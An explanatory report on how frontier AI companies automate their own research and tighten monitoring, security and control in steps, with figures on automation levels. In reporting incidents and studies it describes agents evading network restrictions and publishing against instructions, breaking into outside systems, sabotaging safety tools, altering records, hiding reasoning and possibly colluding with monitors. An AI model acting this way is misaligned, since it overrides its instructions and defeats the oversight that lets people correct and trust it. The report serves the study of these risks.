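# Raising security and oversight step by step as AI companies automate their own research

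## AI agents inside the companies that build them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, now give much of the research and engineering behind their next models to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as code, files and networks to pursue a task over many steps. Automation of AI research means shifting this research and engineering from people to agents. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, often before its public release and sometimes without one.

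An agent with access to a company's code and computers can do damage there by mistake or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals or takes actions its developer did not intend. Companies therefore have safeguards for their internal agents. But the agents keep gaining autonomy and access, so last year's safeguards may no longer be adequate. Many researchers and some of the companies propose tightening security and oversight step by step as automation advances to address this.

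### The working day of an internal agent

An engineer who wants software to run faster on the company's chips can describe the goal to an agent and leave it to work. The agent reads the code, writes a change, tests it and merges it into the shared codebase. Another agent launches experiments and compares the results. Agents also generate and filter training data for new models, and they supply the reward signal, the score that steers a model towards some answers and away from others during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes evaluating and monitoring other models among these internal uses. For example, an agent may grade a new model's answers or search other agents' logs for misconduct.

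By November 2026, agents were writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research. People still choose the broad research directions and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but waiting for them now slows the work. The report cites an Anthropic finding that sessions of Claude, the company's model, spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason to let agents continue without asking.

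An agent inside an AI company can reach far more than a customer's agent, even when both run on the same underlying model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two settings. Customers use a model through a defined interface that limits and logs what they do, and the company has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it. Inside the company, an agent may be able to read proprietary code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Its permissions to read, change, run and spend are more like an employee's. Staff can sometimes rewrite the instructions that govern its behaviour, and researchers often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. Users, journalists and independent researchers, who find faults in public products, cannot see internal ones.

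Some of this has changed since Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026. By August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required monitoring whenever Astra, a model it had not yet released, used tools.

### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is that outsiders may steal research secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) explains how automation makes theft more dangerous, using a hypothetical case in which attackers copy an AI system that can do AI research. Thieves would normally need talented researchers to improve stolen software, but here the stolen agents do that work, so the system keeps improving after the theft. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether agents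 will ever be able to improve themselves quickly enough for this to happen. They also concede that the spread of capable AI has some benefits, such as stronger defences and less concentrated power, but they judge caution better once the AI's capabilities could cause a catastrophe.

An agent that exceeds its authority can also leak secrets without any theft. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for long periods. Staff assigned it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission. It got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network and published its method. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission,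 but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of later record entries built on it.

Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. OpenAI paused internal access to the new model, wrote tests based on the failures it had seen, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. This episode did little harm, but the incidents of July 2026, in which agents under test broke into other companies' systems, were more serious. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier models, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that internal agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing.

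A third danger is specific to automated research. A misaligned agent that helps build its successor may pass on its misalignment. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. An agent that writes training data can plant unwanted goals in it, one that runs safety experiments can falsify the results or slip bugs into the code, and one that grades other models can fail to report the harmful behaviour it finds. If the grader has the same fault it should be looking for, the successor passes its tests and the company gives it the old agent's job. This more capable model then prepares the data and tests for the next one. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle.

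Parts of the cycle have appeared in experiments. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model that sabotaged safety tools without being trained or told to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. In later case studies, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Mislabelling of this kind would make an agent unreliable as a grader.

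By contrast, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no confirmed sabotage when researchers placed models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and asked them to help with safety research. In some scenarios the research concerned the model being tested, which might have given it a reason to interfere. The result is only partly reassuring, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. The full cycle remains a projection, and Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of it as illustrative.

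### Monitoring, alignment and security

In August 2026 OpenAI grouped its safeguards into monitoring, alignment and security. Monitoring is automated or human inspection of what agents do, during the work or after it. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developer intends, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely. Security measures limit what an agent or an intruder can reach or affect. OpenAI describes the three as reinforcing one another.

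If alignment fails, security still limits the damage, since an agent without internet access cannot publish anything online. But security cannot stop an agent from misusing access that its job requires. An agent that prepares training data, for example, has to be able to write that data. The company depends on monitoring to catch this kind of misuse, usually after it has begun. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if both deadlines are met, an agent could have up to an hour after detection to do further harm.

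If security fails, a well-aligned agent will not exploit the gap, and monitoring may catch an agent that does. Neither alignment nor monitoring helps much against a person who steals the model's weights. The thief can run the model on other computers, where the company cannot monitor it, and can retrain it to remove any good behaviour it had.

If monitoring fails, there may be no visible effect. Well-behaved agents still behave well and the security limits stay in place, but the company has lost its main way of finding out if the agents start to misbehave or the limits stop working.

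The three families are also less independent than they look. AI models do most of the monitoring, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that these monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon. If so, one flaw in alignment could weaken all three families at once, which seems a strong reason to keep some safeguards that don't run on the same models.

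### Why control measures assume that alignment has failed

A control measure is a safeguard meant to work even if the agent cannot be trusted. Limits on permissions and monitoring that the agent cannot switch off can both qualify. Alignment training is not a control measure, because it works only by making the agent trustworthy.

Companies have reason to plan on this assumption even if they do not believe that today's agents are hostile, because they have no dependable way to check. Pistillo and colleagues point to "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment tests failed to tell it apart from the models the company uses. A company that relaxes its controls because an agent passed such tests is relying on evidence that a misaligned agent could also have produced.

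Wrongly trusting an agent is also a worse mistake than wrongly distrusting it. Strict controls on an aligned agent waste time and computing power, but controls that rely on an agent's good behaviour fail if it is misaligned, which is when the company needs them. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask that oversight and security hold up against agents that try to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. This exception leaves room to loosen controls if somebody finds a better way to check. OpenAI took a similar position when it wrote about Astra in September 2026. It set a very high standard for alignment but still wanted its other safeguards to detect and contain misaligned actions as "a second layer of defense", during internal development as well as after release.

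### The comparison with a human insider

Organisations have long employed people they cannot fully trust, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents belong in the same category. The paper was written for the United States government, whose agencies now run AI models on classified networks, but its reasoning also applies to AI companies. An insider risk arises when someone with authorised access does harm. The official definitions cover carelessness and honest mistakes as well as malice.

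One example of an insider threat is Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, who used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny others control over parts of it. An AI agent that can launch training runs or edit safety tests could likewise misuse access it already has. Anthropic considered a similar threat in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

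The comparison suggests some useful practices, such as narrow permissions, continuous checks and a plan for withdrawing access. Pistillo and colleagues want organisations to keep verifying reliability rather than rely on a single approval at the time of purchase. They acknowledge that much of the misbehaviour they cite comes from artificial tests and may not recur in ordinary use. Even so, they call the two kinds of insider risk "functionally indistinguishable", which seems too strong.

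AI agents work faster than human employees, and no security office has ever had to review an employee who produced as much as these agents can. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on a project it announced as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through the text those agents produced.

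Programmes against human insider threats look for the occasional individual who misbehaves, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weights. Whatever makes one copy misbehave is likely to affect others in the same situation. Asking a second copy to approve the first one's work therefore gives less protection than asking a second employee, who has a different history and different loyalties. Shared faults need not mean coordinated action, though. Anthropic found that each of the evaluation incidents it disclosed in July 2026 involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done.

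In some respects an agent is easier to manage than an employee, because a company can recreate a situation in which the agent misbehaved and test whether new safeguards work. OpenAI did this after its long-running model misbehaved, recreating a small set of those situations and running the model again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. The replay was imperfect because a model does not act identically each time.

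### Two proposals from April 2025

Researchers described much of this before the incidents of 2026. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, observed that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and that nobody seemed to be governing that stage. The report concentrated on two scenarios. In one, a company unknowingly automates its research with systems that covertly pursue their own goals. In the other, a company uses internal AI to gather enough power, unseen by the public, to threaten democratic institutions.

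Stix and colleagues looked to industries that handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and recommended several overlapping layers of protection:

- tests for covert misbehaviour, and controls against it, before internal use begins
- rules on which people and systems may use an internal model, and for what
- a dedicated team and an oversight board for internal deployment
- disclosure of key safety information to selected staff and government agencies
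- emergency plans drawn up with governments

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, and its four recommendations are roughly a list of things a company must be able to do. Two apply by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Developers should still understand in detail how they train their systems, test them and establish that they are safe, and they should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unapproved training runs. The other two apply by the time agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that result, and their security should be strong enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software.

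Clymer and colleagues described the two thresholds as non-binding communication tools. They warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and asked companies to strengthen control and security measures "incrementally" as they automated their research. In practice, monitoring lagged behind automation. Sixteen months later, OpenAI acknowledged in describing its expanded monitoring system that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

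## Why measures are raised in steps, and the case against it

In principle a company could adopt its strictest safeguards at the outset and leave them alone. The argument for raising them in steps instead has four premises:

1. Some failures appear only when a model does real work.
2. A safeguard that works on one model may not work on the next.
3. Strict safeguards cost computing power and research time, so a company should match them to the risk.
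4. Each stage of use yields evidence that helps the company choose safeguards for the next.

If all four hold, a company does best to widen its agents' access a little at a time, study what happens, and strengthen its safeguards before widening access again.

### How well the premises hold up

Using a model for real work reveals failures that tests miss, because nobody can list in advance everything a capable model might do. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and get harder to interpret as models become more capable. Outside users may find abilities that a company missed, but they have no access to its internal models, so the company has to do more of the searching itself.

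Safeguards also weaken from one model to the next. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. A company that had tested this safeguard only on an early reasoning model would now overestimate how well it works.

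The premise that safeguards are burdensome is true of some much more than others. Logging an agent's actions adds little burden, while having a person approve each one would remove most of the benefit of using agents. Monitors that block actions fall somewhere between. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they generally stop one action at a time, which leaves the agent free to look for a workaround, and blocking more aggressively would plausibly slow the work. The burden gives a company a reason to delay the more disruptive safeguards, but little reason to delay ones like logging.

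Using a model does produce evidence, as when OpenAI replayed its long-running model's misbehaviour against new safeguards, but that evidence can be weak. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a staff survey about model use. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A company that moves to the next stage on evidence like this has learned little from the current one.

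### The continuity assumption

The argument for raising measures in steps depends on the next model not being too different from the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI ability rises fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If so, a company can plan for the abilities that the next few rounds of scaling could plausibly bring and leave more distant ones for later. For example, it can strengthen the isolated environments in which agents run before any agent can copy its own weights out of them.

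The assumption ties ability to inputs such as research effort, so it doesn't limit how much ability can change in a month. Suppose agents do in one month the research that a company's staff used to do in a year. Ability may jump during that month and still follow its usual curve when plotted against research effort. Shah and colleagues accept that if expert-level automated research greatly speeds up progress, there is a significant chance of a large jump in ability when measured against calendar time.

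Shah and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that AI capabilities improve smoothly as inputs such as computing power increase. A historical search for sudden leaps in technologies that people were working hard to improve found several worth more than a century of earlier progress, but such leaps were rare. Average scores over many AI tests have also been fairly predictable. When researchers extrapolated them across a tenfold increase in computing power, they were off by at most 20 percentage points. Scores on single tasks improve less smoothly, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step. The two they describe each involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute.

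An error of 20 points is tolerable in a forecast of exam results, but less so when it is the difference between an agent that usually fails to get around a restriction and one that usually succeeds. The evidence also has a gap, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Many studies vary only a model's size and keep the tools and instructions around it the same, but a better way of using an existing model can raise its abilities cheaply. If somebody outside the company discovers such a method, models already in use gain abilities that nobody has tested.

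Shah and colleagues consider a surprise jump in capability manageable if it does not take a model from incapable to reliable in one go, if such jumps are rare enough for the company to respond to each, and if each affects only a narrow skill. When a jump is that narrow, the model's other weaknesses would probably still stop it from carrying out a complicated dangerous plan.

### When ability outruns the next step

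The obvious objection to raising measures in steps is that a sudden advance may come before the next safeguard is in place. Forecasters who follow automated research closely have already underestimated the speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about double the earlier pace. A company that scheduled new safeguards using the lower forecast would have fallen behind.

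Shah and colleagues reply that safety margins should be wider when progress is less predictable. They also expect AI to do much of the safety work. If agents speed up the development of new models, they can also speed up testing, so a jump that looks abrupt to a person may be gradual relative to the amount of work AI does to prepare for it.

This answers the objection only if the agents doing the safety work are trustworthy. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that control measures can stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm but cannot make it try its best to align its successor, as an aligned model would. They also note that sabotage of novel research may be hard to spot.

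### What a clean record is worth

A misaligned agent may behave well while it believes people are watching. If so, a company could pass through several stages without trouble and learn almost nothing about whether the agent is safe.

A clean month, meaning one without a serious flag, can be weak evidence that an agent is aligned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company initially puts the chance that an agent is misaligned at 10 percent, and that an aligned agent has a 99 percent chance of a clean month. If a misaligned agent hides well enough to have a 95 percent chance, a clean month lowers the company's estimate only to about 9.6 percent. If the safeguards would instead expose a misaligned agent 80 percent of the time, a clean month lowers the estimate to about 2.2 percent. In the first case, further clean months add little if the agent is waiting for a better opportunity.

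A record without incidents is good evidence of safety only if the company knows what its safeguards would catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This tests the safeguards without relying on the agent's honesty. The measured catch rate will probably be too high, because reviewers and models may recognize a test, and the planted flaws can only be ones that somebody thought of. Even so, it is a much better reason to move to the next stage than the absence of incidents.

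### Many small handovers

A series of steps can also go wrong even when each one is sensible. Suppose a manager lets agents merge code that has passed its tests. When the code piles up, she lets other agents check it. Later she lets them choose the next experiment, since they already know the results of the last one. By the end no person is involved, although nobody proposed removing people.

Pistillo and colleagues call this process "Handoff" and divide it into three parts:

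- Execution covers work such as writing research code, preparing data and scoring a model's answers during training.
- Review covers monitoring other agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results.
- Decision-making covers the choice of research questions and experiments, and the approval of steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as an expensive training run, a release or a relaxation of oversight.

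Automation has gone furthest in execution. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 for November. Review is also becoming automated, though less so. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making is the least automated, but in one recent Anthropic project agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was the only meaningful part left to a person.

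Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to explain why a company would keep automating its research. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow end up taking most of the time. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

A hypothetical research project needs 100 hours of human work: 80 for execution, 15 for review and 5 for decisions. Agents would work 20 times faster on any part they took over.

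| Work still done by people | Hours per project | Projects in 1,000 hours | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 10 | 100% |
| Review and decisions | 24 | 42 | 83% |
| Decisions only | 9.75 | 103 | 51% |
| None | 5 | 200 | 0% |

After the first handover, people account for 20 of the remaining 24 hours, so faster agents no longer help much. If agents worked 100 times faster than people instead of 20, the project would still take 20.8 hours. Handing over review instead cuts it from 24 hours to 9.75. Each handover also adds more projects than the one before it (about 32, then 61, then 97), so the pressure to remove people is greatest when only the most important decisions are left to them. Running several projects at once would keep the agents busy, but people would still have 20 hours of work on each.

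The calculation based on Amdahl's law treats human review and decisions only as delays. It estimates how much speed a company gains by removing people, but leaves out what the company loses. Human review may be worth the hours it takes if it prevents a ruined training run or a misaligned successor.

The usual answer to gradual handover is to list in advance the decisions that agents may never make. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish such a list, which could include large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. With a list in place, a person has to propose and defend the last step of the handover. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not specified which.

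Human approval may be a weak safeguard by then. In 86 percent of cases in a recent trial, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. The list therefore needs some check that the people on it still exercise judgement, and the time this takes has to be protected from the pressure shown in the table.

### Competition and delay

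In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect competitive pressure to drive developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects on human oversight. A company that waits for a new safeguard is immediately put at a disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to the public. If better models help build still better ones, a small early lead might grow into a lasting one.

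Anthropic's recent history gives some support to the objection. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR then found that the company was developing its models around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This suggests that a company's concern about speed is not enough to make it slow down. It does not show bad faith, since Amodei was asking for collective action and a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

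Defenders of gradual adaptation can answer that a company under competitive pressure is more likely to accept a modest new safeguard than a permanent set of the strictest ones. Written commitments also help, because they show when a company skips a step. These are reasons to prefer steps to more demanding voluntary plans, but they do not keep safeguards from lagging behind automation. Pachocki concludes that today's voluntary frameworks should become mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

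### Security that comes too late

Some protections are hard to add to a system that people already depend on. Shah and colleagues give the example of limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own authority. Researchers need the weights for everyday work, so the company has to build interfaces for that work before it can harden them and close off direct access. Once thousands of agents also rely on direct access, there is more to rebuild. Crash programmes after a surprise are sometimes feasible, but Shah and colleagues call them expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy.

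The best answer is to separate preparing a measure from switching it on. A company can build the slow parts early, such as restricted interfaces and separate networks, and tighten the permissions they enforce as its agents improve. Monitoring thresholds and approval rules can wait, because staff can change them in days. How early to start on each measure depends on how long it takes to build and how soon the agents will make it necessary. This answer works, but it gives up part of the original case for steps, because the company has to pay for some strict security before it has evidence that its agents make it necessary.

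### Three other plans

A company persuaded by these objections might adopt the strictest measures from the start. It would need no forecasts, and its safeguards would already be in place if ability jumped. But it would have to know already what its future agents will require, and be able to pay for it in the meantime. Shah and colleagues argue that full protection against any possible increase in ability becomes economically infeasible as progress becomes less predictable. The company would also have to keep revising its measures, because even the strictest version of a safeguard can stop working on a new model, as the trouble with chain-of-thought monitoring shows. Adopting the strictest measures from the start makes most sense for protections that are slow to build.

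*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an essay on the blog of the safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes a two-phase plan that changes course once AI has sped up research by a set amount. Under such a plan, a company can keep pace with its competitors and prepare during the first phase, then prioritise safety in the second. Because the company has only one switch to agree on, it is less likely to drift past it than past a long series of small adjustments. But the plan works only if the company notices when it reaches the switch and nothing irreversible goes wrong before then.

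Recent attempts to measure acceleration make the first of these conditions look doubtful. Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks her colleagues' findings show that the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold. If the company and its reviewers can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, a plan with a single trigger needs to set that trigger early, or give someone other than the company the power to declare that it has been met.

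In an essay published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki proposes that further scaling wait for confidence in safety. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards across the industry. Meanwhile, he wants to direct automated research at alignment and build safety cases for successively more capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This approach still involves steps, but Pachocki would hold back the next increase in scale until the evidence supported it, whereas under gradual adaptation work usually continues while the company improves its safeguards.

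TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) points out that Pachocki's essay announces no immediate slowdown, although OpenAI had already paused some training that summer. Kahn finds the argument circular. Pachocki says the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI, but he also wants developers to slow down. The two positions are compatible if the need for defence limits how far a slowdown should go. But Pachocki doesn't explain how to determine that limit, and a company could use the need for defence to justify almost any pace.

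The case for a slowdown also assumes that someone can eventually show the models are safe. Pachocki admits that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and he doubts they will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also says that past advances in alignment came out of general progress in AI, so slowing AI may slow alignment too. The plan is strongest if ordinary safety research can make good progress in the extra time and competitors slow down together. If either condition fails, the slowdown may have no natural end, or may mainly benefit whoever ignores it.

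### Whether automation will accelerate or plateau

How much time any of these plans leaves depends on what automation does to the pace of research. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on this question, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues, who wrote the report, found no consensus. They describe four ways in which things could go:

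- In an explosion, AI automates more and more research, and each improvement speeds up the next. A productivity gain of perhaps 20 percent grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond, while human involvement falls towards zero.
- In a fizzle, AI also automates more and more research, but the results are too small to keep the improvement going, and ability levels off.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI never manages some essential tasks, so people stay closely involved and set a manageable pace.
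- In an expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Shah and colleagues discuss a simple model of whether AI progress speeds up or slows down when AI automates research. In the model, *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is research effort. The growth rate of *A* is θ · *A*^(−β) · *I*^λ, where λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, β describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and θ is a constant. If agents do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power *c*, then *I* = *cA*, and the growth rate becomes θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(λ−β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

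The ratio λ/β therefore has to exceed 1 for an explosion. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for several other kinds of software have medians above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out experiments that need a lot of computing power, which biases its growth estimates upward, and holds computing power fixed, which biases them downward.

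In an explosion, a company that reviews its safeguards every few months would soon be reviewing them too rarely. It would have to tie each step to what its agents can do, complete several steps before they are needed, and be ready to stop when people can no longer follow the research. Gradual adaptation works far better if essential tasks stay with people, because there is time to learn from each stage. The same is true in an expanding pie if progress is not too fast, though the company would have to keep revising which work is done by people and which by machines.

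People could lose control of AI research even if progress fizzles out before any model becomes superhuman, because agents could take over nearly all of the research before their ability levels off. A company that raised its safeguards only in response to greater ability might never reach the level at which it had planned to protect human oversight. It needs to track how much authority it has given the agents as well as how capable they are.

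Amdahl's law has been used to support opposite predictions. The workshop report predicts that work AI cannot do will keep progress at a human pace, while Pistillo and colleagues predict that the same kind of bottleneck will eventually lead a company to take people out of the work. Which prediction comes true depends on whether people keep a task because agents cannot do it or only because the company has not yet let agents do it.

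Evidence since the workshop favours acceleration so far. METR studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

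Outsiders cannot easily check the finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index measures easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement. People who expect a plateau have long argued that AI automates the clearly defined tasks first, and that progress slows when only the messy ones remain. Those who expect an explosion can answer that faster research will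 soon deal with the messy tasks too. Toner and colleagues predicted this kind of stalemate, because each side can explain evidence that seems to favour the other.

A company therefore has to choose a plan before the dispute is settled. If it prepares for acceleration and research levels off, it will have spent money and some research time on safeguards before it needed them. But if it prepares for a plateau and research accelerates, it may have to design those safeguards while its agents are already doing most of the work, including checking one another.

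## Measuring how much of the work agents do and what they can reach

A company that wants its safeguards to keep up with automation first has to measure how much of the research its agents do, how independently they do it, and what they can read, change, run or spend. Otherwise it may learn that agents have taken over a task only when something goes wrong. Most of the figures companies have published measure how much work agents do.

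### Grading tasks from AL0 to AL5

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks and ask which tasks machines can do. For the United States, they rely on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher lists 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does, so it can't show which parts of the job agents have taken over.

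*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a frontier AI company into a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. The operations category, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large computer clusters healthy and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It went into more detail on tasks that call for research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how AI handles them.

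Each task gets a grade from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. Anthropic has since used the same scale for its own research, calling the grades automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Role of AI | How the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing, but the work stays the same |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
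| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Here are three sample tasks, with grades that illustrate the scale and are not Epoch AI's own ratings:

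- An engineer asks an agent to make some code run faster on the company's chips. The agent writes and tests the change, and the engineer checks the result before approving it. This is AL4.
- A researcher designs an experiment and has an agent write the code in large pieces. She chooses between the agent's alternatives and fits the pieces together. This is AL3.
- A team has to decide whether to scale up a training recipe. An agent collects the results of smaller runs and drafts a comparison, which saves hours, but the team does the rest of the analysis and makes the decision. This is AL2.

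A task's grade can change even when the AI doesn't, because the grade describes how a company does the task. If the engineer in the first example stops checking the agent's code, the task moves from AL4 to AL5. This change may be hard to see in the records. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Such work would still count as AL4 because a person approved it, but the approval would provide little oversight.

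Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that internal tests might eventually replace them. The list may also become outdated, because it describes research as people do it. People write memos to summarise their findings, but agents might share findings in some other way. Memo writing would then disappear without anyone having automated it, and whatever replaced it would not be on the list.

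### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic had already published some figures on its own use of AI when it released a broader set in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. OpenAI has reported a different measure, the amount of agent work for each day of human work. The main figures for the extent of automation are these:

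| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time | None given | About 30,000 (August 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (November 2026) |
| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | 5.7 (November 2026) |

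"Leads" means AL4. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic also rated more than 90 percent of its research work at AL3 or above, and found none of the measured work at AL5. By subtraction, between 64 and 74 percent was at AL3. In August, then, an agent typically did large chunks of a piece of research at Anthropic while a person directed it closely.

Anthropic produced these ratings itself, using its own models as raters. If the models misjudge how much a person contributed, every figure in the series may be off in the same direction. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures.

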